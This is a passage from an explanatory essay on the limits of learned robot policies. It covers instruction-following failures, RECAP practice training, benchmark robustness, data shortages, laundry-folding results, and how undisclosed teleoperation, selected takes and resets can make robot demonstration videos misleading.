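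This also happens outside simulation. In six real scenes, Jiang and colleagues named a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 reached for the old object in 80.8% of trials and for the named one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. Yet a simple statistical readout of the networks' internal numbers could accurately identify the named object. The networks had encoded the instruction, but the scene had more influence on the movement, so a better language model inside the robot would not necessarily fix the problem.

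Better data might teach policies to follow instructions. LIBERO's Goal tasks all use the same scene, so the scene can't reveal which task is wanted. On these tasks, π0.5's success without an instruction fell to 10.2%, which means that it had learned to use the words when it needed them. The policies in these tests had also been fine-tuned on scenes that mostly came with one task each, so the results are better evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about the broad models underneath. Fang and colleagues tried a repair that needs no new demonstrations. They computed the robot's movement with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference. The best version raised π0.5's success on changed instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, a small gain.

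### Acting when it should stop

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5 still carried out the original task in about two thirds of trials in two of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. A benchmark would count those runs as successes, but a kitchen robot that hears "my sister's flight is late" should not start moving bowls. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly reports that policies still went through the grasping motion after the experimenters swapped the wanted object for something irrelevant. In this benchmark, models that scored above 90% on the ordinary tests fell to 0% when the conditions changed.

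This overconfidence probably comes from the demonstrations the policies are trained to reproduce, which show people doing tasks but seldom show anyone stopping because a task makes no sense. The policies therefore get little training in when to stop. Overconfidence also worsens the other two problems, since a robot that detected that it had drifted, or that the named object was absent, could stop before the error grew.

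Engineers can add the missing ability separately, as Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy did. But their guarantee no longer holds in unfamiliar situations, where a robot most needs to know when to stop.

### What practice repairs

Physical Intelligence has tested the most complete reply to premise 2 so far. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that combines corrections like DAgger's with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. The model, a predecessor of π0.7, starts from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots.

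For each new task, engineers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake. From these records, a second network, the value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. The engineers use its estimates to judge every movement by its advantage:

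A = rewards over the next N steps + V(after) − V(before)

Each step earns a reward of −1, so V is the negative of the expected number of steps remaining. A failed attempt also receives a large penalty. Suppose a robot assembling a box has an estimated 200 steps left, and after 50 steps it has 120 left. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectation. If it crumples a flap and has 230 steps left after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 200 = −80.

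Movements above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The experts' corrections always get the positive label. The policy trains on all the movements with their labels. During deployment, its prompt includes the positive label, much as π0.7's prompt includes quality labels.

RECAP more than doubled the number of espressos made per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. One robot made drinks for 13 hours straight. For cardboard boxes, the company ran two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. At the end, the robot folded and labelled boxes within ten minutes about 90% of the time. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round before it rose.

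RECAP addresses the cause of compounding error by training the policy on data from situations it created itself. It still depends on people to label attempts, rescue the robot and reset the scene. The robot explores little and mostly gets better at variations of what it already does. Every measured gain was on a task the robot had practised, so sceptics can fairly say that RECAP enlarges the training distribution without showing reliability outside it. That limitation may not matter to an employer who needs only one kind of box folded.

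### What broad training has changed

The other reply to premise 2 is that a model trained on enough variety will tolerate changes that were not in its training. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025), a benchmark that can be used to track progress on this, alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera, changing the arm's starting pose or adding clutter. Some of the ten models tested fell from about 95% success to below 30% after modest changes to the camera or starting pose. Extra objects on the table often had little effect on success, but moving the target object reduced it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions more than they had learned to recognise objects.

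A year later, scores were much higher. With altered starting poses, the best of the ten original models had scored 50.3%, while *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) lists a newer model, QuoVLA, at 87.6% without any training on altered scenes. Across all seven kinds of change, the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 87.8%, about two points more than π0.5. These results considerably weaken premise 2 for small changes to a familiar table.

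ΔWAM's model still scored only 60.9% when the camera moved. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one model scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and, without further training, 80.03% on the 10,030 altered ones, so its failures rose from about one in 31 to one in five. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), the model's score fell steadily from 90.5% at the easiest difficulty level to 56.3% at the hardest. This gradual decline fits the idea that distance from the training data is a matter of degree.

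It is less clear that broad pretraining caused the improvement. Fei and colleagues thought that varied training made models more robust, but π0, one of their examples, fell to 6.6% in their own table when starting poses were altered. ΔWAM's model did well without the large-scale robot pretraining behind several of its rivals. *Flex-π* (2026) reports that the benchmark's published code mistakenly added labels describing the alteration to instructions that should have stayed the same. Scores from papers that corrected this are not strictly comparable with scores from papers that didn't, though the error seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

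### Whether more data can close the gap

Premise 3 is that more data of the current kinds won't be enough any time soon. Brooks bases his version on touch. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and a video of the hand doesn't record what they sense.

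Brooks adds that older engineering helped machine learning succeed with speech, images and text. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing had already turned language into symbols that could be stored. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch. He also doubts that present systems learn the right thing. A policy maps what the robot senses now to what it does now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

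The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks needs. Without much of her sense of touch, the woman was slower and less sure, but she still lit the match, though she had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. The robots trained with RECAP had no touch sensors. They received only camera images and the positions of their joints and grippers, yet they pressed ground coffee flat and locked the filter holder into an espresso machine. Both tasks require force, and the robots did them with two-jawed grippers. These results show that some useful work can be done without touch, but they don't settle Brooks's main claim, which is about matching the dexterity of human hands.

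Goldberg argues that robots have too little training data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data. Brooks explains the gap in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*. The text and video already existed online, whereas companies have to pay people to produce robot data. In a January 2026 interview (Goldberg and Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*), Goldberg still described a massive shortage.

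His conclusion that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away at present rates is partly a provocation, and it depends on two assumptions. One is that data collection won't speed up. The tens of thousands of hours used to train RECAP's model already amount to several years of data, and 10,000 robots recording around the clock would produce 100,000 robot-years in ten years. The other is that a robot needs as much movement data as a language model needs text. A VLA learns about cups and kitchens from web data, so it may need far less movement data, though nobody knows how much less.

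Some hours of robot data are more useful than others. Xing and colleagues' measurements show that each robot dataset is far less varied than ordinary image collections, often by several orders of magnitude. Ten thousand robots in one hall would therefore increase the hours of data faster than its variety. Xing and colleagues also argue that quantity is not the main shortage, because Open X-Embodiment has more episodes than some vision-language models have training images. But that comparison includes only the last stage of such a model's training and omits the hundreds of millions of captioned images used earlier.

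The proposed ways around the shortage have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

**More varied data** has been tested most directly. Xing and colleagues' third object is one example, on a real robot. In simulation, training on altered scenes raised the LIBERO-Plus score of the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* from 80.2% to 91.8%. Both gains came from data chosen to cover a known weakness, but an open world also exposes weaknesses that nobody has identified.

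Researchers have also tested simulation thoroughly, and it works far better for walking than for handling objects. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

**Training on data from working robots** has succeeded in narrow jobs. Ambi collected 22 years' worth of robot data in four years, far more than the largest research dataset Goldberg cites, and used it to extend its robots' work from sorting parcels to stacking them. All of that data concerns parcels, and it is uncertain whether data from working robots can take a robot from one job to thousands. Ambi and Waymo also combine learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit motion planning. Goldberg recommends this approach to others and has a commercial interest in it.

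**Human video** is also unproven as training data, at least for dexterity. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg says extracting exact three-dimensional hand movements from it is an unsolved problem. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras, which should make finger positions easier to recover, but the equipment doesn't record forces. Figure's announcement of its own video plan, which Brooks quotes, gives no measured result for delicate handling.

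Touch sensors would most directly address Brooks's objection, and he describes a promising device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it about ten centimetres away, and moves the robot's fingers by moving their own. The wearer feels some of the force at the joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record contact, so the device collects movement and touch data together. Brooks considers it a step forward but a long way from the full human sense of touch, and no laboratory he mentions has yet turned such data into real dexterity.

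### Today's systems and the method

The evidence supports the claim that today's policies are unreliable far from their training data, but that may change as systems improve. Scores for altered starting poses jumped in about a year, and a reader who relied on the 2025 figures would now be wrong about the best models.

Another theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues comes closest to proving that learning from data cannot produce a reliable robot. It applies to unstable physical systems, in which small disturbances grow by themselves, such as a broom balanced on a fingertip. For some tasks in these systems, a learner that only studies an expert's recordings must make exponentially growing errors, whatever algorithm it uses and however complex its policy.

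The theorem applies only when the learner doesn't know the physics, cannot practise and cannot ask the expert anything further. Its worst case also assumes recordings that stay close to the expert's path. RECAP doesn't meet these conditions, because it lets the robot practise and collects corrections. Reinforcement learning in simulation, which is how robots learned to balance, doesn't meet them either. Brooks's argument is also narrow. If correct, it rules out learning human-like dexterity from video alone, and a company could respond by recording touch. Frank Park's statement that the leading design is "doomed to fail" needs an argument that still holds after such changes, and none of the three mechanisms behind premise 2 provides one.

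However, optimists can't use the absence of an impossibility proof to predict how many years of practice, corrections and touch data a household robot would need, and premise 3 is a claim about time. If every task needs something like the 1,920 attempts that RECAP used for boxes, progress will be slow even though the method doesn't make it impossible. The pace therefore depends heavily on how far skill at one task carries over to others.

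## What laundry folding shows about a robot's ability

Robot companies often film their machines folding laundry, and sceptics often say these films make robots look more capable than they are. Folding was a hard research problem for years, so the recent results are real progress. But folding suits imitation learning better than most housework does, which limits what we can infer about other tasks.

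### Why cloth is hard

Locating a mug on a table takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. Describing the shape of a T-shirt takes many more. Researchers sometimes model fabric as masses joined by springs, according to Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* Even a coarse model with 20 rows of 20 masses needs 1,200 numbers, because each mass has three coordinates. David Held of Carnegie Mellon University told the magazine that the fabric itself is less of a challenge than the number of ways it can crumple and the number of kinds of clothing.

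Much of a crumpled shirt is also hidden. A sleeve may lie under the body, and two layers of thin cotton can look like one from above, so a robot reaching for one layer may pick up both. In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave a robot a touch sensor thin enough to slide between layers of cloth, and using it, the robot learned to pick up either one layer or two.

Laundry also has no fixed place to grip. A mug has a handle, but the corner of a towel may be anywhere in the heap, and it moves when the robot lifts another part. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* adds that a small slip of one finger can make the material bunch up or fall.

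Robots that plan a whole movement in advance therefore do badly. In the common "pick and place" strategy, the robot chooses a point on the cloth, lifts it and puts it down at another point, along a path that it doesn't change on the way. Researchers score the resulting fold by how well the two halves match:

IoU = area where the halves overlap / area covered by either half

Knowable Magazine reports a 2024 study that scored methods for folding a rectangular cloth in half, with 1 being a perfect fold. Pick and place scored 0.41, which means the two halves overlapped on only about 58% of their area, if they lay flat and were the same size. A method called AdaFold, which kept checking the cloth and adjusting the path during the fold, scored 0.83, or about 91% overlap. Modern policies also monitor the cloth continuously as they work.

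### From twenty minutes a towel

Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, began trying to teach a robot to fold laundry in about 2008. His team spent months studying laundry baskets and holding up towels, according to WAMC's *Robots Are Really Bad At Folding Towels* (2015). Ackerman reported in *PR2 Does the Impossible, Folds Towels* that, in one set of trials, the robot succeeded in all 50 attempts to fold towels it had never encountered. A perfect score in 50 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The main problem was speed. Over several years, Abbeel cut the time for one towel from 20 minutes to a minute and a half, according to *The Difficulty of Creating a Laundry-folding Robot*, Slashdot's summary of an NPR report.

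A robot could reliably fold unfamiliar towels long before anyone built a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so success with new towels is weak evidence that these newer models can handle the open world.

Companies that tried to sell folding machines found clothing harder. At a trade show in 2018, a reporter from The Verge put a black T-shirt into Laundroid, a $16,000 Japanese machine. It jammed, and engineers needed about 15 minutes to get the shirt out. They said its cameras could recognise only the brightly coloured shirts they had brought for the demonstration, according to the report that Mind Matters (2019) quotes. The maker later filed for bankruptcy. FoldiMate, a rival that showed a $980 prototype in 2019, had gone silent by 2022. Laundroid is a clear example of premise 4, that celebrated demonstrations stayed near the training data, because it failed on a shirt whose colour differed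 from those in the demonstration.

Learned systems coped better with such changes. SpeedFolding, presented in 2022, learned from 4,300 recorded actions to smooth and fold a randomly crumpled garment. It succeeded 93% of the time and folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems. Its developers reported that it could handle garments of new colours, shapes and stiffness. Even so, Michigan Public said in the headline of *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here* (2022) that the robot was probably slower than its readers.

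By the summer of 2025, the equipment had become cheap. In *Lessons from a Laundry-Folding Robot*, the journalist Joanna Stern describes a machine from the startup 7X Robotics that worked in her basement for a few days. It consisted of two arms costing about $2,000 each, some webcams and a laptop. It had never been in her home before. It folded only T-shirts, taking two to three minutes for each.

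### Why folding suits imitation learning

The robot spent most of those two to three minutes flattening the shirt. It picked the shirt up, dropped it on the table and moved it around with both arms until it lay flat. After that, Stern writes, the folding was no problem. This largely explains how a robot can cope with endless kinds of crumpling. It can keep pulling at the cloth until the cloth reaches a familiar state, so it doesn't need a separate fold for every heap. In terms of premise 2, it turns an unfamiliar input into a familiar one. Few other household tasks allow this. For example, a robot can't simplify an unfamiliar washing machine by moving it around.

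3L3C's *Robots Folding Laundry*, an article on a marketing blog, argues that cloth is an ideal training ground for imitation learning because folding it doesn't require tight tolerances or high forces, and mistakes can be undone. The source is weak, but the argument fits the mathematics of compounding error, in which a mistake does little harm if the robot can undo it, as when it drops a towel and loses a few seconds.

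The chance to try again also improves success rates. Suppose that each attempt to fold a towel works 80% of the time, that attempts are independent and that a failure only leaves the towel crumpled. A robot that can try three times will then fold

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

of its towels. If every failed attempt with a wine glass breaks the glass, success stays at 80% however long the robot has. Real attempts aren't independent, since a towel that was difficult once may be difficult again, but the example shows how a robot with mediocre skill can post an excellent score on cloth.

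Other features of folding also make it easier for a robot. The robot can stand at one table with fixed cameras, so it doesn't need to balance or navigate. It can move slowly, which gives the cloth time to settle. Small errors are acceptable, since a shirt with a slightly crooked sleeve is still folded. Practice doesn't use up materials, as it would with eggs, because anyone can shake out a folded towel and use it again. At one training centre in the Chinese province of Hubei, as many as 100 humanoids at a time train on actions such as folding clothes, ironing and wiping tables, according to BGR's *China's Robot Schools Are Training Humanoids To Fold Clothes And Wipe Tables*. A folding video from a robot with that kind of training shows it doing something typical of its training.

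Force is a less certain part of the explanation. Gripping a towel too hard does no damage, so a robot can fold without measuring force. But Benjie Holson had expected some of his household challenges, such as spreading peanut butter and turning a key, to require force sensing, and Physical Intelligence's robots did both without it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a wrist camera shows the rubber fingers and the object deforming, which gives the policy an indirect measure of force. He says he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. Folding is therefore easy for present methods, but they can also do some harder tasks.

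### How well robots fold now

Rivière and Denain (2026) give the best collection of results in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI. They count folding as successful if an average person would find the result satisfactory, and allow the robot ten times as long as a person would take. The table gives their figures for Physical Intelligence and Dyna Robotics, a Californian company that sells folding robots to businesses. The last row describes a newer run by the French startup Gobano Robotics, reported in Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*.

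| Robot | Items and conditions | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | 95% success | About a fifth of a person's on simple items such as towels |
| Physical Intelligence | Harder items, such as jeans | 75% success | At most a tenth of a person's on jeans |
| Dyna | More than 850 napkins in one 24-hour run | 99.4% success, no interventions | About 60% of a person's |
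| Dyna | More than 200,000 towels in three months, for ten commercial clients | 99% passed for quality | No comparison given |
| Gobano | White towels, one 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry | 99.5% success | 68% of a worker's output |

The success rates fall as the items become more varied. White towels and napkins are nearly identical, T-shirts differ in size and print, and jeans are stiff and heavy. Physical Intelligence's shirts also had to be buttoned before the robot started. At its failure rates of 5% for T-shirts and 25% for jeans, a load of 25 T-shirts and five pairs of jeans would average 25 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.5 failures. The owner would have to refold two or three items, which most people would probably accept.

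Dyna's figure of 60% of human speed is hard to interpret. Its robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, the person in the comparison took about a minute per napkin, which is slow for a plain square. The fold may have been elaborate, the person may have worked slowly, or the percentage may count only the time when the arms were folding.

According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), Dyna's model DYNA-1 at first needed frequent human help, then ran alone for eight hours, then for 24 hours at a low rate, and finally for more than 24 hours at a high rate. Dyna trained it with a reward model, a second network that scores how well the work is going, so that the robot could detect its own errors and practise recovering from them. Like the RECAP results, this is evidence that practice on one task can greatly reduce compounding error on it.

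Training for Gobano's robot, Toutatis, also started with human demonstrations. The robot then practised thousands of times in simulation, and it is now trained on data from its working hours too, according to HuffPost Greece's *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*. When it gets stuck, it drops the towel back on the pile and tries again later. These retries take time, which helps to explain how the robot can have a 99.5% success rate but only 68% of a worker's output.

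Households can buy folding robots too. In February 2026 the startup Weave Robotics announced Isaac 0, a stationary machine already in its first customers' homes. It costs $7,999 and can't fold large blankets, sheets or inside-out clothes, Hart reported in *This $7,999 robot will fold (some of) your laundry*. When it gets stuck, a remote employee corrects the mistake. Weave also works with Physical Intelligence. Adding Weave's data to the early, general stage of a model's training halved interventions per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

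Rivière and Denain also report evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence's model π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, and Dyna's robots have folded in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. These results matter more to the dispute over unfamiliar inputs than the endurance runs do, because the setting changed and, in the Physical Intelligence test, so did the objects, although the task stayed the same.

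### What a video, a success rate and a business can prove

A video of a robot folding a shirt proves that the hardware and the policy can fold that shirt, in that place, at least once, provided the video involves no misleading editing or hidden operator. This is useful evidence because people once thought the task was out of reach, but it doesn't show how often the robot fails.

Viewers tend to infer much more, which would be sensible if the robot were a person. Someone who folds shirts neatly can almost certainly also unbutton one, find the matching sock and pull a sleeve the right way out, because people pick up these skills in ordinary life. But a robot may have learned only to fold. As in Gao and colleagues' trials, one kind of success may be a poor guide to another, so there is little reason to assume that a robot that folds well has the other skills a person would have.

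Figure's towel video is a good example because the company describes exactly what it changed. The model, Helix, had previously sorted packages, and Figure taught it to fold towels by adding only a new dataset, without altering the network's design or its training settings. Figure presents this as a step towards general-purpose humanoids, and it is good evidence that one method works for two very different jobs. But the robot needed towel data before it could fold towels, so the result doesn't show that skill with packages carried over to cloth. Sceptics and optimists can both cite this video correctly, since sceptics are usually talking about what a particular robot can do and optimists about what the method can learn.

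A success rate is better evidence if the trials are described. Dyna's 99.4% means about five failures in 850 napkins, and a buyer can expect a similar result with similar napkins. The figure doesn't measure how well the robot folds shirts. Testing another 10,000 napkins wouldn't either, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise only for the kind of item tested. For a household, a trial with 50 varied garments in an unfamiliar home would be more informative than one with thousands of napkins.

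The definition of a failure matters just as much. If a robot returns a difficult towel to the pile and folds it an hour later, one company might record a success and another a failure followed by a success. Success rates can also obscure human help. A robot that folds 95% of a load alone has the same success rate as one that does so with several remote corrections, although the second is a very different product because it still depends on a person.

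A folding business provides evidence that no laboratory test can, because customers send towels whether or not they suit the robot. In its commercial trial at Monster Laundry, Dyna folded 200,000 towels in three months, or about 2,200 a day. 99% passed, which left about 22 a day that did not. Dyna's robots in hotels and laundries run for up to 16 hours a day, according to the German technology site heise online. It is reasonable to conclude that imitation learning and practice can produce a robot that reliably does one repeated task, and that sceptics are wrong to say these robots are only good for videos.

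However, a business can succeed by keeping its problem narrow. A laundry can give the robot only towels and leave the sweaters to a person. Rivière and Denain still classify household folding as "validated in lab", short of even a pilot deployment, because nobody has commercially deployed a robot that folds the full range of basic clothing. Weave chose folding because it is a bounded task with measurable outcomes, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. The sale of Isaac 0 shows that customers will pay for a robot that still needs human help, so sales figures alone can't establish autonomy.

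Learned robots also compete with single-purpose machines for work on uniform goods. Money Today's *손으로 접던 수건, 로봇이 척척* (2026) reports that a South Korean laundry company uses a device that spreads out and stacks more than 800 towels an hour. A worker first places the towels in a loading area, and the output is about 2.5 times that of the earlier, mostly manual process. The device doesn't yet fold, though its makers plan to connect it to folding machines. A towel business can therefore be profitable without open-world ability, so its success is weak evidence of that ability. The advantage of a learned robot would be moving to a new job with little effort. Dyna trained DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of first-person human video, and Dyna Robotics (2026) claims that robots can use it to master new physical tasks after a few hours of local fine-tuning. Success on a series of unrelated jobs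 would be much stronger evidence of general ability than folding another 200,000 towels.

### The rest of the laundry

Before clothes can be folded, somebody has to collect and sort them, load the machine, choose a programme, and dry them. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet do the whole process reliably. Many of the other steps lack the features that make folding easy.

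Collecting clothes takes the robot away from its table. It has to find a sock behind a door, decide whether the sweater on a chair is dirty, and carry a basket around whatever is on the floor. Companies have started working on this. According to the newsletter The Rundown, Weave's newer robot, Isaac 1, moves on wheels, looks for dirty clothes and handles hampers, with remote operators on standby.

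Sorting laundry takes less dexterity than folding it, but sorting mistakes can be permanent. A robot can refold a badly folded wool sweater, but if it puts the sweater in with a hot wash, the sweater may shrink too much to wear. A model pretrained on web text has probably learned that wool shrinks, so the harder part may be finding the care label inside a crumpled garment and holding it where a camera can read it.

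Buttons and inside-out clothes require more dexterity. Rivière and Denain exclude anything that needs unbuttoning from their definition of basic laundry, and they report that a robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. To turn a sleeve, the robot has to reach inside it, grip the far end and pull it back through, and for most of that time the fabric hides the gripper from the cameras. Spreading the shirt flat doesn't help, because it can lie flat and still be inside out.

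The washing machine may be the part of doing laundry that best tests open-world ability, because models differ in their dials, menus, detergent drawers and door catches. In July 2025, Figure's chief executive posted a video of a robot loading the machine in his home. According to Futurism, he added clothes to the basket while the robot worked, so the scene wasn't completely scripted. But loading is only part of using a washing machine, and Rivière and Denain list new appliance interfaces among the problems that remain open even for the most advanced household robots.

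Errors also add up over the whole chore. If it had eight steps and a robot did each one correctly 95% of the time, it would get all eight right in only 66% of loads (0.95⁸). Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can take 30 minutes to fold a load and still save its owner time, because the owner can do something else. The robot saves less time if the owner has to come back to undo buttons, turn sleeves and start the machine.

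## How robot demonstrations are made and what a success proves

Premise 4, the claim that the celebrated demonstrations stayed near the training data, is hard to test because companies seldom publish what a robot practised before filming. They also often omit who controlled the robot and how many attempts it needed. A video of a real event can therefore still mislead viewers.

### Who controls the robot

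On 10 October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at the launch of the company's Cybercab robotaxi near Los Angeles. "Optimus is not a canned video," Musk said at the event, according to Understanding AI. The guests did meet the robots in person, but Tesla employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions and controlled some of the robots' abilities remotely, according to The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed insiders. One of them said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software. A senior Optimus engineer later acknowledged the human help, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted*.

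The robots did walk by themselves, so the event was fair evidence about their bodies and balance, but not that software could tend a bar. Musk didn't mention the operators in his webcast remarks, though at least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, said he had been "fooled", The Star reports.

Musk was more open about an earlier clip in which Optimus folded a shirt. In a follow-up post quoted by Gizmodo, he said the robot could not yet do this autonomously, and promised that it would one day manage without "a fixed table with box that has only one shirt". With only one shirt in the box, Optimus would not have had to pull a garment out of a heap or tell a shirt from a towel, even if it had been acting autonomously.

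Since then, viewers have suspected hidden operators even without proof. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus handing out water knocked some bottles off a table, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that some viewers thought a remote operator had just taken off a headset, and that the cause is unknown. Musk says that nobody was controlling Optimus when it did kung fu at a film premiere two months earlier, but outsiders cannot check either account.

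Clear labels would remove much of this doubt, but a small audit suggests that many makers don't provide them. On 28 October, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six makers for a statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, had such a statement, and one from AgiBot had a partial label. Five had no statement: three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTech. The audit did not assess the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions to read.

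It is unclear who runs Token Runner or how it chose the ten videos, but anyone can repeat the count because it uses only the makers' own pages. Ten videos are too few to estimate a rate for the industry. A missing label doesn't mean that a person was controlling the robot. Unitree marked one post "Fully Autonomous" in September, but left the label off the launch post for its newest robot. That launch post received 14.7 million impressions.

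A robot can truthfully be called autonomous without choosing what to do. Unitree described a kung-fu performance as fully autonomous, but Intelligence Age's *Inside the Robot Mind* points out that the robots were replaying moves recorded from people. Nobody was steering them, and keeping a robot upright through such moves takes excellent engineering, but the robots weren't watching an opponent or deciding when to kick. According to NDTV, Chris Matthieu, whose company makes cameras for robots, said in May 2026 that most humanoids people see either have a remote operator or keep to very specific paths and chores.

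### Takes, speed and resets

In early 2026 Figure released a video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher, a sequence of 61 actions in four minutes without human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the footage took. There is no evidence that Figure picked the best of many takes, but a simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that a robot gets each action right 95% of the time and that errors are independent. It will then complete all 61 actions in

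0.95⁶¹ = 4.4%

of its runs. If the company films 100 runs, which takes less than seven hours, the chance of getting at least one perfect run is

1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

So a robot that fails more than 95% of the time can still star in a flawless video.

The same calculation suggests that Figure's robot was fairly reliable at each action. If it had got each one right only 80% of the time, it would have completed the sequence about once in 800,000 runs, and no company would film that many. A long unbroken take therefore sets a rough minimum on the reliability of each step, which a ten-second clip of a single grasp hardly does.

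Speeding up the footage hides how slow most robots are and makes hesitation hard to see. Benjie Holson originally required normal-speed video from anyone who attempted his household challenges. He dropped the rule in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his January 2026 follow-up, joking that it was impossible to make robot companies comply.

People can also rescue a robot or reset the scene. The clearest documented case is from a race in Beijing in April 2026. A clip of a robot called Lightning spread widely online, but the robot had crashed into a barricade, fallen and waited for its handlers to stand it up, according to Scientific American (2026). All the entrants ran on a dedicated course that they had rehearsed, and only 38% ran autonomously. In a household video, a single cut could hide someone putting a dropped sponge back on the counter.

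Some videos leave it unclear whether the robot finished the job. After Holson's first round, several readers complained that the cleaning looked performative, with a lot of sponge-waving and no proof that the surface was clean. Holson responded with a new task in which a robot must wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

The most important omission for premise 4 is what the robot trained on. A company can record hundreds of demonstrations in one kitchen, train a policy on them, and then film the robot in the same kitchen with the same pan. The robot would look the same as one on its first visit. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, for example, shows two humanoids resetting a bedroom in under two minutes. Figure says its model learned these behaviours "just by adding new data", but doesn't say whether the data came from that bedroom.

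### How the makers respond

Figure's most ambitious response to such doubts was a May 2026 livestream of three humanoids taking turns to sort packages at its headquarters. The company had planned an eight-hour shift, according to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that the run continued past 24 hours and 28,000 packages. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) reports the company's later count of about 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds.

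Nobody can choose the best take of a livestream or speed it up, so this was much better evidence than an edited clip. People could still dispute what counted as a failure. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced "zero failures" after the first day. Experts consulted by Business Insider noticed pauses and occasional errors, according to a summary by Goargula AI News (2026). Both accounts could be true if Adcock counted only breakdowns and the experts also counted mishandled packages. Some viewers doubted that the robots were working alone. Figure says they had no remote operators, but a broadcast can't prove that, any more than meeting Optimus in person could.

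1X labels individual scenes. The reviewer Marques Brownlee said that a video of its home robot Neo was almost all teleoperation and that the company had marked the two exceptions. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied that everything with an AI label in the video was fully autonomous, Token Runner reports.

A few companies publish success rates. Figure reported that its robot succeeded 56% of the time in one set of trials, counting any run in which a person had to step in for safety as a failure. Physical Intelligence has published success rates and packing speeds from customers' sites, including one where a remote team helps the robots. Admitting to failures is bad publicity, so these figures deserve more trust than a perfect video, though the companies still choose the tests.

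The table sets out which problems each kind of evidence can exclude.

| Possible problem | Uncut video | Livestream | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steers the robot | No | No | Only if help counts as failure |
| The maker picks the best take | No | Yes | Only if every run counts |
| The footage runs too fast | Only with a clock in view | Yes | Only if the maker also gives times |
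| Someone resets the scene | Only if the camera sees everything | Only if the camera sees everything | Only if resets count as failures |
| The robot trained on that room and those objects | No | No | No |

Only the last row bears on premise 4, and none of the usual responses addresses it. To address it, a company would have to describe its training data or let someone else choose the test. In Holson's challenges, someone else did choose the test, at least in part.

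### The Humanoid Olympics

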